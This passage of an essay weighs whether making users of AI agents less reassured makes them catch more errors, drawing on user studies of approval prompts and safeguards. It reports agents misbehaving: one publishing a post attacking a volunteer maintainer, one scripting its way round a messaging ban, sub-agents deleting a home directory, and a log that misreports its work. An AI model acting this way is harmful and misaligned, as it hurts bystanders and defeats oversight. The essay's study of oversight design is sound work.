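In the experiment, the effect seemed to wear off almost immediately. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 errors. When one successful task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, but those 11 tasks came from just six people, so this is only suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed 39 per cent of hidden errors before they had met a visible failure and 40 per cent afterwards.

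Learning about their own mistakes seemed to help participants more. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, including errors they had missed. They fixed 51 per cent of the hidden errors in the second round, compared with 28 per cent in the first. They did extra checking in about 91 per cent of the tasks in both rounds, so they improved by checking the right things rather than by checking more often. This is the best sign in these studies that people can become better at detecting an agent's errors, which is the kind of effect that advocates of shared space claim it has on drivers.

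Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everybody did the second round after the first. Two thirds of the tasks also contained an error, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Real agents fail much less often on simple jobs, so a designer who wanted the same alertness would have to keep planting failures. Li and colleagues suggest something like a flight simulator for agent users. More than 90 per cent of participants who noticed the attack with the help of a reminder or an alert said they would be more cautious in future, but the study did not test whether they were.

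### Users who rely on a safeguard

Yan's experiment comes closest to testing whether people take less care when they know that something else is protecting them. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry and had them supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and spending. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. In another, an AI reviewer let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

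| | Approved every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People asked to approve every action refused 60 per cent of the unrequested actions and about 6 per cent of the necessary ones, so J was 0.54 and their refusals were not random. Their refusal rate was far better than that of Anthropic's testers, probably because Yan's prompts were few and in plain English and 7 of the 18 actions were out of bounds.

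People with the AI reviewer had good reason to be more suspicious. The reviewer had let through eight harmless actions, so seven of their ten prompts concerned something they had not asked for. They still approved slightly more of these unrequested actions than people who saw every action, though the difference may be chance. If it is real, they may have assumed that the reviewer would have stopped anything serious.

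The group that wrote its own rules did clearly worse. Part of the 67 per cent is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action got no prompts about it, so those who answered were more permissive. But selection does not explain why 60 per cent of all unrequested actions ran, counting those the rules handled automatically. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

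Writing rules may have made people feel protected and so take less care, which would be risk compensation. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules gave no protection beyond a prompt. They may instead have thought they had already settled the matter, or that an action their own rules sent them must be acceptable. The groups differed in several ways at once, so Yan's study cannot show which explanation is right. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

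Some approvals were not really mistakes, since nearly everybody let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as unrequested but is fairly helpful. The pattern held when that action was excluded, with approval rates of 32 per cent for people who saw everything, 40 per cent for those with an AI reviewer and 61 per cent for those with their own rules.

### The missing experiment

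None of these studies gave an agent a working safeguard and told only some users about it. Yan's three groups had different safeguards as well as different information, and Anthropic's testers did not include a group who knew that a classifier was also checking. A published test of this kind may exist, but from these studies we cannot tell how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost when users hear of it and become less careful. Road researchers estimate this loss for brakes and seat belts.

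The shared folder at the housing charity would suit such an experiment. Everybody would use the same agent, and deleted files would stay recoverable for 30 days. The researchers would tell one group about the storage, say nothing about it to another, and tell a third group about it while also pointing out the files that look like contracts. They would include the third group because honest, specific information might make people more careful than silence does. Every group could keep the storage, because until somebody tries to restore a file, people who see the same message will behave the same way whether or not it exists. The researchers can therefore calculate what would have been lost under each message without it.

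The researchers should record how many jobs people give to the agent and how many harmless deletions they refuse, to see whether people retreat from using it. They would measure checking by counting the files that people open before approving. To measure detection, they would have the agent occasionally try to delete a file that somebody needs, and calculate J from the share of these errors that users stop. Each folder should also have a colleague who later needs one of the deleted files, so that the researchers can count losses to third parties.

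The groups would have to be large. To detect a rise in the share of errors that users catch from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people who each meet one planted error. If users who know about the storage catch 14 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers roughly did, and users who do not know catch 20 per cent, that is about 610 people per group. If silence doubled the rate to 28 per cent, about 130 would be enough. Planting several errors per person would reduce these numbers, but it would also teach people to expect errors.

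The experiment should last at least several weeks, since an afternoon's test would mostly measure how cautious people are with something new. At 50 prompts a day, each person would see about 1,000 prompts in four working weeks. The researchers could plant each person's first error at a random point, so that some people see it after 10 prompts and others after 900. The main comparison should use only that first error, because anybody who catches it has been warned about later ones. Some people in the uninformed group will discover the storage for themselves, so the researchers should ask everybody at the end what they think happens to a deleted file.

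## Whether the street precedent holds for AI agents

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, the case for withholding reassurance from an agent's user rests on the example of streets and on partial evidence from software. It needs six premises to be true:

1. People who get less reassurance take more care.
2. They can turn that care into errors caught.
3. The care lasts.
4. The people who take more care are the ones at risk, or they protect the ones who are.
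5. No plainer measure does as well, such as limiting what the agent may do.
6. The designer can do it honestly.

The argument for shared space needs the same six premises, with drivers in place of users and speed humps in place of limits on the agent. Each premise may be true only for some tasks, so the argument could work for a user checking a payment but fail for one whose agent posts on public websites.

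### Whether less reassurance makes people more careful

Drivers respond to changes that they notice and that affect their driving, and people who use AI seem to do something similar. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made decisions after seeing an AI's recommendations. When a participant's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, the software made them wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before deciding. These pauses reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also lists extra clicks and disclaimers as ways to slow users down and make them rely less on AI. People also adjust to the stakes without prompting. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the study's programming tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more on a high-stakes task.

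A forced pause adds a step but leaves every reassuring signal in place, so the pauses may have worked by giving people time to think, without making them uneasy. The same experiment also tried to reassure participants when their trust was below 5. The software displayed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, then gave its recommendation. People still relied on the AI too little. Empty signals meant to worry people may be just as ineffective.

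A driver who reaches a shared square has to drive through it, but a user can also often turn off whatever bothers her, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, deliberately added friction. One participant, who copied the AI's text word for word, rejected the friction. Another, who never copied whole ideas, easily worked around it. These are individual cases, but they suggest that the people who most need slowing down are the least willing to accept it. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A company that makes its customers nervous could therefore lose them to a competitor that does not. The street precedent is most plausible where someone other than the user, such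 as an employer, chooses the settings.

### What a driver sees and what a user sees

Care does seem to help people catch errors. In the programming experiment, 16 people each fixed a hidden error in one task and missed one in another. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the error. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since finding an error can make people feel thorough. An agent's user also has an advantage over a driver, because she can usually stop and look for as long as she likes.

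At 30 km/h, an attentive driver can stop for a child who runs out 14 m ahead. She sees the child directly and does not have to work out why the child is there, because braking is the right response to almost every hazard. If she notices too late to stop, her low speed still makes the impact less severe. So a driver who slows down out of caution protects people even if she gets no better at spotting them.

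An agent's user mostly sees an account of the work, which may be incomplete or wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state. Two participants noticed this, one because the software flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching. In a separate task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

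Most of these errors involved something missing from the screen, so reading it more carefully would not reveal them. The nearest equivalent on a street is a cyclist hidden behind a van. A cautious driver can slow down in case someone is there, but reading more slowly does not make an agent's mistake any smaller. To get a similar benefit, the user would have to give the agent smaller tasks or ones that can be undone.

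What the interface displays makes a large difference to whether people notice an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next gave twelve people three kinds of summary of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a text that cited its evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A third study tested an interface that built on these findings. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

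The task matters at least as much. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 8 per cent of the hidden errors in one task and 75 per cent in another. Care is therefore useful when users can find the evidence of an error and know enough to recognise it. A designer who wants users to catch more errors should first put that evidence on the screen, which means telling them more.

### Whether the care lasts

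Drivers do not seem to get used to ice, perhaps because small skids keep reminding them of it. Agents make plenty of small mistakes, which could serve as similar reminders. But *Safety Nudges* cites research showing that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings, and its own participants saw its warnings for only about a week. People also become less cautious when an AI performs well. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking the AI at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Their experiment also suggested that alertness after a failure soon fades.

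A designer can supply the reminders. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the user catches them. Suppose a user sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so she meets a dangerous one about every 20 working days. One planted error a day would make prompts worth refusing 21 times as common and give her only 2 per cent more to read. Software has an advantage over streets here, because a town cannot stage a hazard in the road every day.

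The planted errors would have to look like real ones, and users would have to know that they exist, or the designer would be deceiving them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users who miss a planted error could be given a break, different duties or retraining. They also acknowledge that measuring how well people supervise an agent is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. No trial in their paper shows that planted errors keep agent users alert for months.

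Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that has no equivalent on streets, though they have not measured it. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent could then become harder to check, whereas a paved square stays the same when drivers stop paying attention.

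### Who takes care and who gets hurt

Induced caution suits agents better than streets in one respect. A driver is protected by her car, while an agent's user often stands to lose her own files, money or reputation. If the agent is about to overwrite her thesis, the person made nervous is also the one at risk, as with Tullock's spike.

The street precedent breaks down when an agent's mistakes harm people other than the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2 per cent of jobs and that a one-minute check catches 60 per cent of them. Each check then prevents 0.012 mistakes on average. If the user loses half an hour to each mistake, a check saves her an average of 0.36 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so skipping it makes sense for her however alert she is. If an outsider also loses ten hours to each mistake, a check saves the two of them about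 7.6 minutes on average. Making the user more aware of the risk to herself won't give her a reason to check, though holding her responsible for the outsider's loss might.

On streets, blind pedestrians suffer most from this mismatch, because care cannot make up for a missing kerb. At least three groups are in a similar position with AI agents.

Novices can see the interface but may not be able to judge the agent's work. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed the fewest hidden errors. People who often used agents were no better at fixing errors than people who did not, which suggests that practice with agents did not help. Making novices nervous may therefore lead them to stop using the agent, or to approve its work anyway and feel worse about it, but is unlikely to help them catch many more errors.

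Disabled users may be unable to use the cue that a design relies on, though there is very little evidence on this. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant said written explanations could be useful for screen readers, which read a screen aloud, but more participants preferred visual material. The three summaries in the second study all relied partly on screenshots with the important parts highlighted in yellow. A blind user could not check an agent's work that way unless the software also described the pictures. Friction can also burden disabled users more than others, since typing a folder's name takes a moment for most people but much longer for somebody who controls a computer with a single switch. If a designer removes a spoken message that a check has passed and leaves only a picture to inspect, only blind users lose the information they relied on, as happens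 when a council removes a kerb.

Outsiders affected by an AI agent have no interface to it. In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to a widely used charting library that volunteers maintain. According to Willison (2026), one of them rejected the change because he thought an AI had written it, and the agent's account then linked to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the volunteer describes the post as a personal attack of about 1,100 words, meant to shame him into accepting the code.

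The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept his personal data from leaking but did not protect the volunteer. He said he had not read the post before it went up, and that when the agent told him about comments on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

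Nobody has verified the operator's account. The volunteer estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it. Even if the agent did write the post on its own, a less reassuring interface would probably have made little difference, because the operator had chosen not to look and had almost nothing to lose.

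The volunteer was in a worse position than a blind pedestrian in two ways. First, a driver can see a white cane, and seeing people on foot is part of what slows drivers in a shared space. An agent's operator may never see the people affected, so their presence does not make him more careful. Second, blind people can avoid a street they know is dangerous, although doing so is a real burden, but the volunteer had no way of knowing that this agent existed until it contacted his project.

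### Limits on what the agent may do

A speed hump slows drivers whether or not they feel uneasy. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on what it can do, such as a spending cap, a block on deletion, or an hour's delay on outgoing email. The best argument that such limits are not enough is that people use agents for jobs nobody has fully planned, so designers cannot foresee every risk. Blocking every risky action would also block much of the useful work.

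Softer safeguards can be weak. *OSGuard* (2026) tested an agent on computer tasks that it could already do, with hazards added. With no safeguard, the agent reached its goal but broke at least one safety rule in 37.8 per cent of runs. Guardrails, which check actions and can interrupt them, brought only a small improvement. Agents can sometimes get round even a firm restriction. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way round a ban on broadcasting messages.

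The same study describes a worse failure, in which the safeguard was only a written instruction. Thousands of sub-agents lost their instructions when they ran out of working memory and deleted the user's home directory. An instruction is like a painted line, which works as long as somebody pays attention to it, while taking away the agent's permission to delete files is more like a bollard. The study recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent's instructions, by restricting its access, isolating it and requiring a person's authorisation.

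Limits of this kind are already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 per cent of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. For the two to be equally reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Choosing the second would cut reviewing by about a quarter without making users uneasy.

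Lower speed limits, roundabouts and narrower carriageways all cut casualties without making drivers uncertain. The strongest evidence that uncertainty adds to safety is the Laweiplein, which had far fewer collisions than expected of an ordinary roundabout. There is no comparable result for agents. Limits on what an agent can do and user caution can also reinforce each other, since an agent that cannot do much harm needs fewer prompts, and people who see few prompts are more likely to read them.

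### When a safeguard backfires

Risk compensation is a possible objection to limits and other safeguards, because users who feel protected may check less and give the agent more to do. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Let H be the number of harmful errors that get through (earlier, H stood for the share of bad actions a user refuses). Then

H = N × p × (1 − s) × (1 − r)

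where N is the number of tasks, p the share of tasks with a harmful error, s the share of errors that the safeguard catches, and r the share of the remaining errors that the user catches. The model assumes that the user is as likely to catch an error that the safeguard missed as any other. In every row below, p is 0.02.

| Situation | N | s | r | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, no safeguard | 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
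| Safeguard, user stays careful | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Safeguard, user delegates twice as much and checks less | 200 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Careless user, no safeguard | 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Safeguard, user just as careless | 100 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

When the careful user relaxes, harm falls by 0.16 instead of 0.64, so she loses three quarters of the safeguard's expected benefit. She is still better off than without the safeguard, and the agent has done twice as much work for her. The careless user gains far more because she was taking little care to begin with.

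Let N₀ and r₀ be the values before the safeguard, and N₁ and r₁ the values after it. The safeguard backfires when H is higher afterwards, which means

N₁ × (1 − s) × (1 − r₁) > N₀ × (1 − r₀)

or, after rearranging,

(N₁ / N₀) × (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀) > 1 / (1 − s)

With s at 0.8, the right-hand side is 5. The relaxed user doubles her tasks and doubles the share of errors she misses, so the left-hand side is 4, and the safeguard still helps because 4 is less than 5. If she delegated more than two and a half times as many tasks as before and still missed twice the share of errors, the safeguard would do more harm than good.

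If she gives the agent no extra work, the worst she can do is stop checking altogether, so that r₁ is 0. The safeguard can then backfire only if r₀, the share of errors she used to catch, is greater than s, the share the safeguard catches. That is unlikely with a strong safeguard such as Anthropic's classifier, which stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did, but quite possible with a weak one. If a safeguard catches 10 per cent of errors and its users used to catch 40 per cent, it backfires if their rate falls below about 33 per cent, which strong claims about the safeguard could cause.

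*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that developers may relax too, letting an agent guess and fail more often when its mistakes are easy to reverse. In the model, that raises p. If p rose from 0.02 to 0.03 for the relaxed user, H would be 0.96, more than the 0.8 she had without any safeguard. The paper proposes counting each reversal against the agent's reputation, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

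The assumption that catches are independent is too generous. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed than the ones it blocked, so the errors that remain are probably harder to catch. If a careful user caught only 20 per cent of them, H would be 0.32 instead of 0.16, even though she had not relaxed. The model also counts every error as equally bad and leaves out the value of the extra work the agent completes.

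These numbers also provide the strongest argument for hiding a safeguard. If the careful user never learns about it, H stays at 0.16, a quarter of its value when she finds out and relaxes. Half of that fourfold difference arises because she gives the agent less to do, which is a benefit only if the jobs she holds back are not worth doing.

### Whether a designer can do it honestly

Leaving something unsaid is not always deceptive. Towns don't tell drivers which lamp posts would collapse in a crash, and nobody feels cheated. Other changes are open, as when a council removes a kerb in full view. Interface friction can be open too. *Drag or Traction* recommends telling users what the friction is for, and in *Adjust for Trust* a ten-second wait improved participants' decisions even though they could hardly have missed it.

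A useful test is whether the design would still work after the designer had explained it publicly. A pause passes this test, and so does a true warning about particular files. Hiding a recovery system to keep people nervous fails it, because that works only if users don't know the system exists. Users who find out may also doubt the company's other statements, including true warnings.

Secrecy also makes a safeguard easier to take away. If a company never tells customers that deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, it can cut the period to seven days, or to none, and few people will complain. Outside researchers cannot easily test a safeguard they don't know about. This matters especially for outsiders, who depend on safeguards they did not choose.

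European law supports the same conclusion for some systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) summarises Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as saying that people who oversee high-risk AI should be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. A person who wrongly believes that every deletion is final does not understand the system. A file-tidying agent would probably not count as high-risk, but hiring software can. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests questions for developers of hiring software, such as whether it offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, and whether overseers know how their overreliance could harm applicants.

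The law could still produce empty compliance. A regulator might accept a checklist recording that the overseer was warned about overtrust, or might require a test in which researchers count the errors overseers catch over a period of work. Studies of approval prompts suggest that people can know the dangers and still click through, so only the test would show whether the oversight works.

### Verdicts on the six designs

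Correcting a false claim of safety is right whether or not it makes anyone careful, because software should not make such claims. It is also the first remedy when people trust a weak safeguard too much, since the harm comes from what they were told about the safeguard.

The best way to induce caution is to be candid and specific. The warning about the 20 doubtful files makes Ines less comfortable, but unlike a general notice, it also shows her which files to check.

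Friction is justified before rare and serious steps, especially irreversible ones. The better versions make people think as well as wait. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Before seeing the agent's list, Ines could write down which documents the charity must keep. She would probably think of the lease, and the software could then look for it. Users who can't complete the step in its usual form need another way to do it, and everybody should know why the step is there.

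Omitting the 30-day storage gives the best results in the invented example, but it fails the honesty test when it hides something people need. The designer doesn't have to mention the storage beside the delete button, but the help page should describe it, and so should any message to a colleague whose file is gone. This gives up some of the benefit, because a few users will read about the storage and become less careful.

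Exaggerating risk is a mistake even if the false alarm works once. It uses up attention that users will need for real alarms, and a user who discovers the exaggeration has good reason to ignore the next alarm.

Removing a safeguard to make users careful is the design closest to De Drift and the hardest to defend. Removal could help only if the safeguard was causing more harm than it prevented, and even then a designer should first correct the claims made about the safeguard or improve it. Removal could also take protection away from people other than the user, who cannot compensate by taking more care.

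Induced caution is therefore defensible only under fairly narrow conditions. The software's statements must be true, and the safeguards must stay in place. The user must be able to find the error from the evidence in front of her, and must be asked to look for errors rarely enough that she can keep paying attention. She must bear most of the loss herself or be accountable to the people who do. Firm limits should already guard against the worst outcomes, since she will sometimes miss an error.

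A payment to a supplier can meet all of these conditions. Suppose an agent prepares an invoice for payment and the bank details differ from those on the last one. The software displays both account numbers without a tick, along with a notice that it cannot verify the change and a request to confirm it by phone. The paying company bears any loss, and a cap limits its size. An agent that publishes posts about strangers meets almost none of the conditions. Its operator may lose nothing, and the people it writes about cannot check anything beforehand, so the sensible measure is to block any post about them that an identifiable, accountable person has not read.
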